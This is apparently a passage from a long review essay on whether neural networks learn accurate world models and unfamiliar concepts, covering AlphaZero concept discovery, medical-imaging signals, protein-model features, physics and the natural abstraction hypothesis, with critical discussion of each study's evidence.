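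The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the training that led a network to encode Newton's variables also made its forecasts worse. Kepler's description is also correct for one planet and a fixed sun. The original orbit study generated its data by solving Kepler's equation, with no forces between the planets, so every training orbit was an exact ellipse. Newton's law would have an advantage only in new situations, such as a second star passing through the system. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to handle such cases better, but this is speculation.

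The evidence that the short-context network computes forces is also weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. The force can be calculated from the next position and the two before it, so a probe might recover it from any network that predicts accurately enough. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't intervene on the network to check whether it used the force. In their data, the sun also had the same mass in every system, which made the force easier to learn.

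### Simulating worlds in text

Language models have done better as simulators. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict how a text environment responds to an action. For example, if someone opens a drawer in a simulated house, the model should describe what is inside. On new episodes, both models gave exactly the right response more than 98% of the time in a household environment and a science laboratory, and 77 to 79% of the time in an online shop.

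A simulator also has to stay consistent over many steps. The researchers let other AI systems attempt tasks inside the simulated world, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the rate the same systems achieved when working in the real environment from the start. For one simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 in the house, 0.91 in the laboratory and 0.92 in a text adventure, but 0.67 in the shop.

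Li and colleagues name several conditions for good results:

- The model needs training on actual transitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger language model, reached only 77% in the house and 73% in the laboratory when it had just three examples to go on.
- More complex environments need more data and larger models. Accuracy in the house levelled off at about 20,000 recorded episodes, while the shop needed about 70,000.
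- The training data should include varied behaviour. In the laboratory, using episodes from four AI systems instead of one raised the consistency ratio for a weaker system, GPT-4o-mini, from 0.49 to 0.81.
- Open-ended environments need some contact with reality. When the simulated shop started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The household simulator also worked well with new layouts and room types, so it hadn't just memorized the training houses. These results are good evidence of correct dynamics in structured environments, but they don't show what the models represent. A replay can succeed even if the simulator gets some irrelevant details wrong. In the house and the laboratory, the simulators received a full description of the starting state, including things a player couldn't see, so they had fewer hidden facts to infer than the vault predictor.

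### How far do the failures generalise?

Most of the networks that failed were small by current standards. Larger ones may do better, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the taxi experiments, a narrower network trained on the same random walks made fewer illegal moves than the large one, and its map was of similar quality. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with mostly poor results. They gave each model ten force values per solar system without saying that the numbers were forces. The test is therefore weak evidence about newer models, or about how the same models would have done with a clearer question.

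The worlds in these studies are also narrow. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately chose simple ones, and present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control requires an accurate model. If every training orbit is an ellipse, rules that work only for ellipses fit the data as well as general rules do. More varied training data favors rules that hold everywhere.

The most important objection for unfamiliar concepts is that a network may predict well using variables nobody thought to test. Inductive-bias tests require researchers to specify the true state in advance, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network with a better but unfamiliar description of the world could fail such a test and look much like a network with a jumble of rules of thumb. LRC partly avoids this problem because it compares the model's predictions with the model's later encodings,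 so the vault's owner could compute it without knowing what any part of the latent state means. A low score would show that the predictions don't match the later encodings of the camera's images. A high score would be harder to interpret, because without the true state the owner couldn't tell whether the predictor tracks the diamond or only something easier to predict, such as the lighting.

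## Does AlphaZero hold chess concepts that grandmasters lacked?

To find variables that nobody thought to test for, researchers have to start from the network rather than from a list of human concepts. The most direct attempt used AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Chess suits the purpose because both players see the whole board, so if AlphaZero's model is richer than a grandmaster's, the difference must lie in its concepts or in how much it calculates.

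AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The network learned only from games the program played against itself, so it can't have copied its concepts from human games.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to look for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers labelled positions from 100,000 human games with concepts that a program can compute. They took some of these, such as king safety and mobility, from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and programmed another 116 themselves.

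They trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and stage of training. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and the probes' accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network. Probes on the raw input or on an untrained network did worse. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from the difference in piece counts alone. The implied piece values converged on roughly those that beginners learn.

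The probe for Stockfish's overall score was badly wrong in a few positions. In all 12 of these where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, which Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to do because the engine's search plays out such exchanges first.

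The human concepts explained AlphaZero's earlier layers much better than its later ones. Late in training, Stockfish's count of material became harder to read from the later layers. When the researchers split the activations into factors without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the factors from the later layers.

### Extracting a concept from the search

Five of the same researchers then helped Schut and colleagues look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, the M − H part of Kim's diagram. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge", something useful for a task with the irrelevant parts removed. It represents each concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer.

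To find v without labels, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with one that it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after t moves of each line. The problem is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T.

The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the rejected one at every step. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, sets most of those entries to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice they need some margin. Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the rejected one. With a margin of 1, the condition is 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second activation no weight.

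Rejected lines that branch off later supply further inequalities. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequalities reverse. Schut and colleagues skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves, because such positions should involve ideas that the program learned late.

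To choose which layers to study, the researchers fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, then compared the *rank* of the two sets of activations, which is the number of independent directions each set spans. In layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, so at least 412 directions appeared only in AlphaZero's games. In layer 23 the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw descriptions of the positions had nearly equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones, so a greater variety of boards doesn't obviously explain the difference.

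Schut and colleagues take this as evidence of knowledge that only the machine has, but the evidence is weak. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison shows which of the network's directions are active in human games, not which concepts the players have. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in tournaments. It would help to know how much the rank varies between two sets of human games, such as games from different periods.

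### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The method produces many vectors, including some that stand for familiar ideas and some that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept those they could teach to a weaker network. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions where the inequalities for v also hold. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others.

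This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the reported concepts, students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes had the same effect as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so they may have learned general chess skills from the prototypes as well as the intended concept.

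The second filter tests for novelty. Let uᵢʰ be perpendicular directions that summarise the activations from human games, and uᵢᵃ the same for AlphaZero's games. Using k directions of each kind, the novelty score is

min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖².

Each term is the error left after rebuilding v as well as possible from one set of directions. For example, if v = (3, 4), the only human direction is (1, 0), and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1), then the human error is 16, the AlphaZero error is 9, and the score is 7. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

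A positive score is weak evidence of novelty, because directions from human games might reconstruct the vector almost as well. The comparison also favours AlphaZero's directions, because the researchers fitted the vectors to positions from its games. The stronger test was whether the world's best players already knew the ideas.

### Teaching four world champions

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts over three rounds, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting repeated puzzles twice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

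| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

For the fourth grandmaster, the 2023 preprint gives a final score of 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal's table gives 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 points, which fits the preprint's figure.

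Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. If the puzzles were independent, chance would produce a change this large about one time in fifty. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because the paper's counts imply at least 0.32 if it is calculated across concepts. Even with the larger error, the gain is probably not just luck in which puzzles came up.

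One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves an apparently pointless bishop move. White plays the bishop to g5, Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The grandmaster had suggested going straight to e3, which looks better because it doesn't give Black a free pawn move. But the pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White then stands better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

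In another puzzle for the same concept, White quietly improves the queen's position and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called part of AlphaZero's plan "not natural". Their score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four puzzles.

The five concepts without a gain are harder to interpret. The new puzzles may have been more difficult, or the grandmasters may have overthought them, as Schut and colleagues suggest. With four puzzles per concept, one lucky guess in the first round could hide a real improvement.

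### New concepts or new priorities?

Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The bishop example was new because AlphaZero combined these ideas and put the combination ahead of material. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also tried to relate the concept in the bishop example to known ones by fitting a graph of how concepts influence one another. The graph linked it to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to recapturing pieces.

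A new combination of simpler ideas can still be an unfamiliar concept. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others, is such a combination, and players who recognise it don't have to work it out each time. AlphaZero's concept would be similar if players could use it to recognise when a weakness is worth more than a queen. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what their two example puzzles have in common. The study is therefore better evidence that AlphaZero has unfamiliar priorities than that it has a set of distinct new concepts.

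The marking adds to the doubt, because a grandmaster could score better by learning to imitate AlphaZero's style, even if another move was as good. McGrath and colleagues found that such stylistic preferences can vary between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. One trained network gave one of these replies a probability of 92.8%, and another network gave the same reply 5.5%. Those figures come from the networks without search, and the later study should have reduced the problem by ignoring lines of similar value. Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero learns to play the best move against a perfect opponent, while people can exploit a tired or weaker one.

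### Michie's test

The idea of judging a machine by what it can teach is much older than AlphaZero. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning, which *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes. Weak learning improves a program's performance with data. Strong learning also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong learning further requires that people who study this output do better on new examples than people who study the training examples alone.

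The AlphaZero study had no such comparison. No grandmaster solved both rounds of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and none studied its lines in randomly chosen positions, as some of the student networks did. The improvement might therefore have come from practice, or from the grandmasters realising that these puzzles reward strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for surprising ideas. They call the human study "preliminary". The method also falls short of Michie's standard for strong learning, because it produces vectors and puzzles, and the researchers had to write the descriptions themselves.

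Researchers can include a control group without recruiting world champions. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learn a task from earlier participants. Some groups include a machine among those participants, and others are entirely human. The researchers planned to compare the groups' performance, including in the last generation, and to count how often people described the machine's counterintuitive strategy in writing. This would help distinguish the effect of learning a strategy from that of ordinary practice, though success wouldn't show that the strategy was new to experts.

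Researchers could also test whether people recognise the concept itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having a model teach through conversation and quizzes. Researchers would then ask the pupil to predict whether, for example, "superhuman chess concept 23" applies to a new position. The grandmasters never learned which puzzles belonged to which concept. Sorting new puzzles correctly would be much better evidence that they had learned a particular pattern than matching a few more of AlphaZero's moves.

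### Later work on chess networks

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) adapted the concept-vector method to look for six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. In early layers the vectors identified positions with a given concept up to about 85% of the time, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65%. The paper describes the later layers as increasingly "alien".

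A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers have to choose a move and may drop or re-encode information they no longer need for that. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracked a chess network's move probabilities through its layers on a puzzle that requires a bishop sacrifice. An immediate capture led in the early layers, with a probability of up to 87%. The sacrifice stayed below 2% until layer 5, took the lead at layer 12 and finished at 93%. A probe for material gain might well do worse on such late layers, even though human players already understand that it can be worth giving up a bishop to win something bigger.

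*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites earlier work that used sparse features to find tactical concepts in a chess transformer. It also contrasts the human-aligned concepts found in AlphaZero with the machine-specific ones that Schut and colleagues taught to people.

Putting a concept into words remains difficult. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores an explanation of a move by how well the motif it describes generalises to new positions. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly for explanations, often relying on superficial features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other, much as Schut and colleagues had contrasted lines of play, and the average score nearly tripled. This method could help explain new combinations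 of known ideas, but the score doesn't test whether people learn anything from the explanations.

### Concepts that nobody could learn

The AlphaZero study wasn't designed to find unlearnable concepts, and its teachability filter would have removed many of them. The student network would probably have failed to learn any concept too complicated to teach with a modest number of examples. The filter removed 97.6% of candidates, but this doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human reach, because many of those candidates may have been familiar concepts or patterns specific to one position. The search also covered only concepts that a single sparse direction can represent.

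Passing the filter also doesn't show that people can learn a concept. The student had the same kind of network as its teacher and received the teacher's exact move probabilities, while the grandmasters saw only a few lines of play. Some of the five concepts without a gain might therefore be unlearnable for people, but four puzzles and a limited amount of study are far too little evidence to establish this.

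Explanations can even make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai et al., 2020) reports experiments in which people playing simple two-player games were given rules that a program had learned. Rules within what the paper calls a "cognitive window" helped people do better than those who learned by themselves, while rules outside it made them do significantly worse. Unsuitable teaching could also explain why scores fell on two of the AlphaZero concepts. Schut and colleagues propose giving grandmasters more time and letting them play against AlphaZero from each position, so they could see how it responds to the moves they would have chosen.

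## Have networks trained on medical and scientific data found signals that experts missed?

A medical scan can contain information about a patient that no doctor has learned to see, whereas a grandmaster can see every piece on a chessboard. Researchers can check a network's answers against the patient's records, but it is harder to find out what those answers are based on. The network might be using features of the patient's body or differences in how the hospital took the image.

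### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. On new patients, the networks estimated age with an average error of about 3.3 years. They also told men from women with an AUROC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. The AUROC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC for smoking was 0.71.

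Heat maps of the pixels that mattered most for predicting sex highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, which is the centre of the retina. The maps don't show how these areas differ between men and women. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot and colleagues, 2021) hints that the fovea, the middle of the macula, matters. Its network was right for 85% of healthy eyes at a new clinic but only 69% of eyes with disease in the fovea.

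*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari et al., 2023) went furthest. The researchers studied pictures of what influenced their network, wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes differ, and tested the guesses on two further sets of photographs. Five held up in both. For example, male eyes had longer retinal vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been no better than chance at telling male eyes from female eyes and improved markedly.

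The patient's sex is not observed here. The signal very probably comes from the eye, because people can measure the vessels without the network.

### Race from X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, and the result held at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists can't do this. The cue the networks used is much less clear here. Of the obvious explanations, body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race when coarse or fine detail was filtered out of the images, or when they were given only part of an image.

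Gichoya and colleagues concluded that proxies of this kind did not explain the result. But *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the settings used to take and process X-rays affect predictions of race. Lotter traced this partly to biases in two widely used collections of X-rays.

Race is again an unobserved fact, but an unusual one because it is a social category. It can therefore leave traces through a person's body, their health, or the clinic and machine they had access to. Nobody has shown how much each contributes.

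### How to detect a by-product of data collection

Suppose two hospitals scan equally many people. At hospital A, 80% of them have some disease, and at hospital B, 20% do. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one. A randomly chosen patient with the disease comes from A with probability 0.8, and a randomly chosen healthy person comes from B with probability 0.8. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

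0.8 × 0.8 + ½ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80.

That AUROC would look respectable in a paper, even though the network has learned nothing about the disease. Within either hospital its AUROC is 0.5, so the simplest check is to compute the AUROC separately for each hospital, machine and protocol, which is possible only if someone recorded them.

Testing at a new hospital also helps, but if both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable machines will still pass. A real signal can also weaken because the new patients are different, as with the diseased eyes. The best check is to break the link between machine and illness, by scanning the same people on several machines or assigning people to machines at random. Researchers who suspect a particular cue can also measure it directly, as Delavari and colleagues did.

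### Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA

A more recent case comes from *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the firm Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from them. The training group had 81 people, about half of them with the disease, and the test group had 25 people from a separate study.

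Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to find which features the diagnosis depended on. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, all strongly correlated with the length of the fragments. This was unexpected because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation, the chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. The researchers then built a simple statistical model from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates.

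| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 test subjects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap too much to tell from 25 people whether fragment length is the best of the three. If the result holds, the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's will be a fact nobody had observed before, although biologists already measure fragment length to look for cancer.

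Goodfire warns that the signal might come from how the samples were collected. This is a real risk because white cells break down in blood left too long and release their own, longer DNA. The researchers ranked the measurements within each person to reduce differences between batches. Their final model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is weak evidence against a general difference between patients' and healthy people's samples, provided that the Parkinson's study handled its samples similarly. A proper check would be to process patients' and controls' blood in the same batches, with the labels hidden. Leaving portions of one sample to stand for different times would also show how much handling can change the DNA lengths.

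### Features that match no known biology

The Alzheimer's study began with a diagnosis, but other researchers extract features without one. Biology suits this approach because its databases contain many labels to compare the features with.

Most of this work uses protein language models, which learn by predicting missing amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) extracted 10,240 features from each layer of a small one, ESM-2 with 8 million parameters, and compared them with expert labels in the Swiss-Prot database. *RumiFold* (2026) did something similar for a language model that had learned to fold proteins. Two other papers studied models trained on which genes are active in single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, and *Dissecting and Steering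 Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* examined one layer of another network.

| Study | Features that match known biology | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | under 20% | none for a network with randomized weights |
| *RumiFold* | 13.7% | 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder |
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | 52.4% | – |
| Kendiukhov, scGPT | 31.0% | – |
| *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity* | about 64% | about 34% for the raw activations |

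The percentages aren't comparable with one another, because each study had its own rule for a match. Simon and Zou give an example of how much the rule matters. One of their features activates on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain they tested, and nowhere else. Its precision P, the share of its activations that are correct, is 1. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall R, the share of the labelled amino acids that it finds, is only 0.011. The usual combined score is

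F1 = 2PR / (P + R) ≈ 0.02.

If recall is instead the share of domains found, R and F1 are both 1. Simon and Zou used this second definition and counted a match when F1 exceeded 0.5.

In most of these studies, a large share of the features match nothing in the reference databases. These features could be new biology, but there are other explanations, including that the databases are incomplete. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, extracted 40,960 features from a larger version of ESM-2 and found 6,421 that activate on coherent short stretches of protein. Their reference database lists only about 350 such motifs, and they tested 270, so most of the features had nothing to match. About 400 of the features respond almost exclusively to a single type of amino acid, which isn't new biology.

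Features can also reveal missing labels. One of Simon and Zou's features activates on a known motif called the Nudix box. It also activated on a protein that wasn't labeled as having the motif, and a second database confirmed that it does. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated this kind of search and identified at least 491 missing labels for the shapes of protein domains. These are fairly modest unobserved facts, because biologists already knew the motif or shape and just hadn't recorded it for that protein.

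None of this work tested an unmatched feature in an experiment. Hou and colleagues selected 1,404 features related to how stably proteins fold and used them to better predict the effects of mutations, but they evaluated their improved designs only on a computer. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features for known causes of heat resistance in small antibodies, along with amino acids that nobody had characterized as stabilizing, which it calls candidates. MIT News reports that Gujral, who worked on another protein study, expects people to learn new biology by looking inside models once they are much more powerful.

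If a language model describes every feature, none are left unmatched, but a fluent description doesn't show that a feature corresponds to a familiar concept. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 features of a newer protein model, all described by GPT-5. The features do carry information about enzymes. When the researchers left a whole subclass of enzymes out of training, the features still identified its broader class 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for short runs of amino acids. The paper also lists 169,859 groups of possible unknown enzymes, but the researchers found these by searching existing labels for keywords, not by using the features. The paper's breakdown of the groups by enzyme class adds up to only about 24,600, and nobody has tested them.

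The same family of models has produced impressive laboratory results. Biohub (2026), the research organization that released ESMC, calls it and its companion tools a "world model of protein biology". Its researchers used these tools to design small proteins to bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and 36 to 88% of the most compact kind did so in the laboratory. This is strong evidence that the models' predictions reflect real proteins rather than quirks of the databases. But the experiments tested the designs, not the meaning of any particular feature.

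### Viruses in genomes and switches in cells

Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. One feature seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. In a rare outside test of a single feature, *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature identified prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.79 for a conventional tool.

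In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues used up to seventeen models to look for prophages missing from the published list, and found 305 candidate regions. They reviewed these by hand and judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. Many of the rest appeared to be other mobile DNA that resembles viruses. The 22 are good candidates for previously unobserved prophages, but the concept of a prophage is decades old.

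Genes are often active together without one controlling the other, so a model trained on snapshots of cells could learn which genes are active together but not which ones control others. To test whether the cell models had learned about control, Kendiukhov used data from experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time. Kendiukhov checked whether turning down a transcription factor, a gene whose product switches other genes on or off, specifically changed the features containing its known targets. It did for only 3 of 48 factors, or 5 when the autoencoder was trained on a wider range of tissues.

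Geneformer therefore seems to have learned a good deal about which genes go together but very little about what happens when one changes, much like a network with an accurate latent state and poor dynamics. Kendiukhov uses "novel" to describe the 99.8% of Geneformer's features that a simpler mathematical method missed. More than half of those features match known biology.

### Laws and concepts in physics

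Physics offers a cleaner test because researchers sometimes know the exact laws behind the data. In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) examined a network that predicts how a thin gas flows around cylinders. Its training data came from simulations of the Boltzmann equation, which governs such a gas. The researchers expected the equation's structure to leave some pattern in the network's weights, the numbers that connect one layer to the next. They found that the weights in the first and last deep layers were distributed much like random numbers from a bell curve, and concluded that the network had reached the right answer without physical insight.

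That doesn't follow. Replacing the weights with other random numbers from the same bell curve would ruin the predictions, so the arrangement of the weights must contain information that their overall distribution doesn't show. The study also didn't probe or change the activations, which is where researchers found the Othello board. As with the simulated orbits, the network could predict well within a narrow range without learning the general law. It takes a position and a measure of how thin the gas is and returns the flow there, so it could work like a very smooth table of solutions.

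There is better evidence that networks recover physical concepts from raw data. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe a network trained on the apparent positions of the sun and planets as seen from Earth. Its narrowest layer came to encode angles as seen from the sun. They also discuss networks that search particle collisions for signs of a new particle. Physicists usually do this by calculating the *invariant mass* of what comes out of a collision. For two outgoing particles with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂, in units where the speed of light is 1, it is

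m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|².

When a heavy particle decays into two others, physicists can calculate its mass from measurements of the two. Many such events produce a bump in a graph of the calculated mass. In one study, a network received only basic measurements and still separated the new particle's events from the rest. After the researchers reweighted the events to make the graph flat, the network could no longer separate them.

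This is certainly evidence that the network relied on information about the mass. Boge and de Regt go further and take it as vivid evidence that the network had worked out the mass by itself. But if the bump is nearly all that distinguishes the new particle, any method would fail once it is gone, whatever variables it uses. More importantly, they point out that the physicists had to know about invariant mass to flatten it. Someone without the concept might not have noticed what was missing. Like a probe, the method can confirm a human concept in a network but can't find an unfamiliar one.

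The best candidates for unfamiliar concepts in Boge and de Regt's paper come from ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) built a set of training pictures whose only useful patterns were ones that people don't notice and that a little noise destroys. A network trained on these pictures still did well on normal test pictures, so the patterns are real, at least in pictures from that source. Testing the patterns on pictures from different cameras and collections would help show whether they belong to the objects in them. Boge and de Regt, following the philosopher Cameron Buckner, suggest that such patterns might be useful to science even if people can barely grasp them. That would make them unfamiliar or perhaps unlearnable concepts, but nobody has yet found one that led to new physics.

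Some physicists hope to skip the concepts and have networks flag unusual events. They train a network to compress and rebuild pictures of ordinary collisions, then flag any picture it rebuilds badly. In an early test with simulated data, this method picked out the sprays of particles that come from top quarks, even when up to 10% of the training pictures contained them. Another group then trained a network on top quarks and treated the ordinary sprays as the anomaly. Boge and de Regt report that this network did worse than picking at random. The first test had probably worked because pictures of top quarks are more complicated, and the network was flagging complicated pictures.

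The first result therefore came largely from the researchers' choice of which events to call normal, and swapping the two groups is an easy way to check for this. Physicists have since used related methods on real collisions. Malone reports in *AI's black box problem* that they have found no new particles so far, and that a 2024 search by the ATLAS experiment at CERN found no significant departure from accepted theory.

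## Do more capable networks come to share human concepts or leave them behind?

Many features of the networks trained on proteins and cells match nothing that biologists have named, and nobody yet knows whether more capable networks will have more such features or fewer. If more capable networks come to share human concepts, most of what they learn that people don't know will be facts nobody has observed, which ordinary words can express. If their concepts diverge from human ones, people will need new concepts to understand what the networks have learned.

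Christiano and colleagues describe three ways a network's ontology could differ from a human one. The network might work at a lower level, tracking atoms where people think of solid objects and liquids. It might work at a higher level that people lack, for example by making long-term predictions from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. Or it might be "messy", with computations that fit neither description. They think the first kind is a useful mental picture but unlikely in practice, and the third worries them most. They recognised some of the internal structure of 2021 language models, but not much, and thought models might become harder to understand as they passed human abilities.

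The three kinds differ in how hard they would be for people to understand. A translation from atoms to diamonds would be long, but every step would make sense. A law of social change would be an unfamiliar concept, but people might learn it as they learned about inflation, which also describes a whole economy rather than individual shoppers. A messy network might contain concepts that people could not learn, because there may be no short explanation to teach.

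### Natural abstractions

The most detailed argument for expecting shared concepts is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away. The motion of each molecule in a kettle makes no difference to someone across the room, but the temperature and the amount of water might. Any system that makes predictions at a distance therefore benefits from learning the same few summaries. According to the hypothesis, these are mostly the concepts that people already use.

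Wentworth and David Lorell turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025). Suppose a network and a person give the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but explain the observations with different hidden variables. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the pictures from two cameras in the vault. Let Λ be a variable in the network's model and Λ′ a variable in the person's. The theorem has two conditions:

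- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: an observer could work out Λ′ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If both hold, Λ′ is a function of Λ. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) and Λ′ = f₂(X₂). For a fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. So Λ′ takes only one value for each value of Λ.

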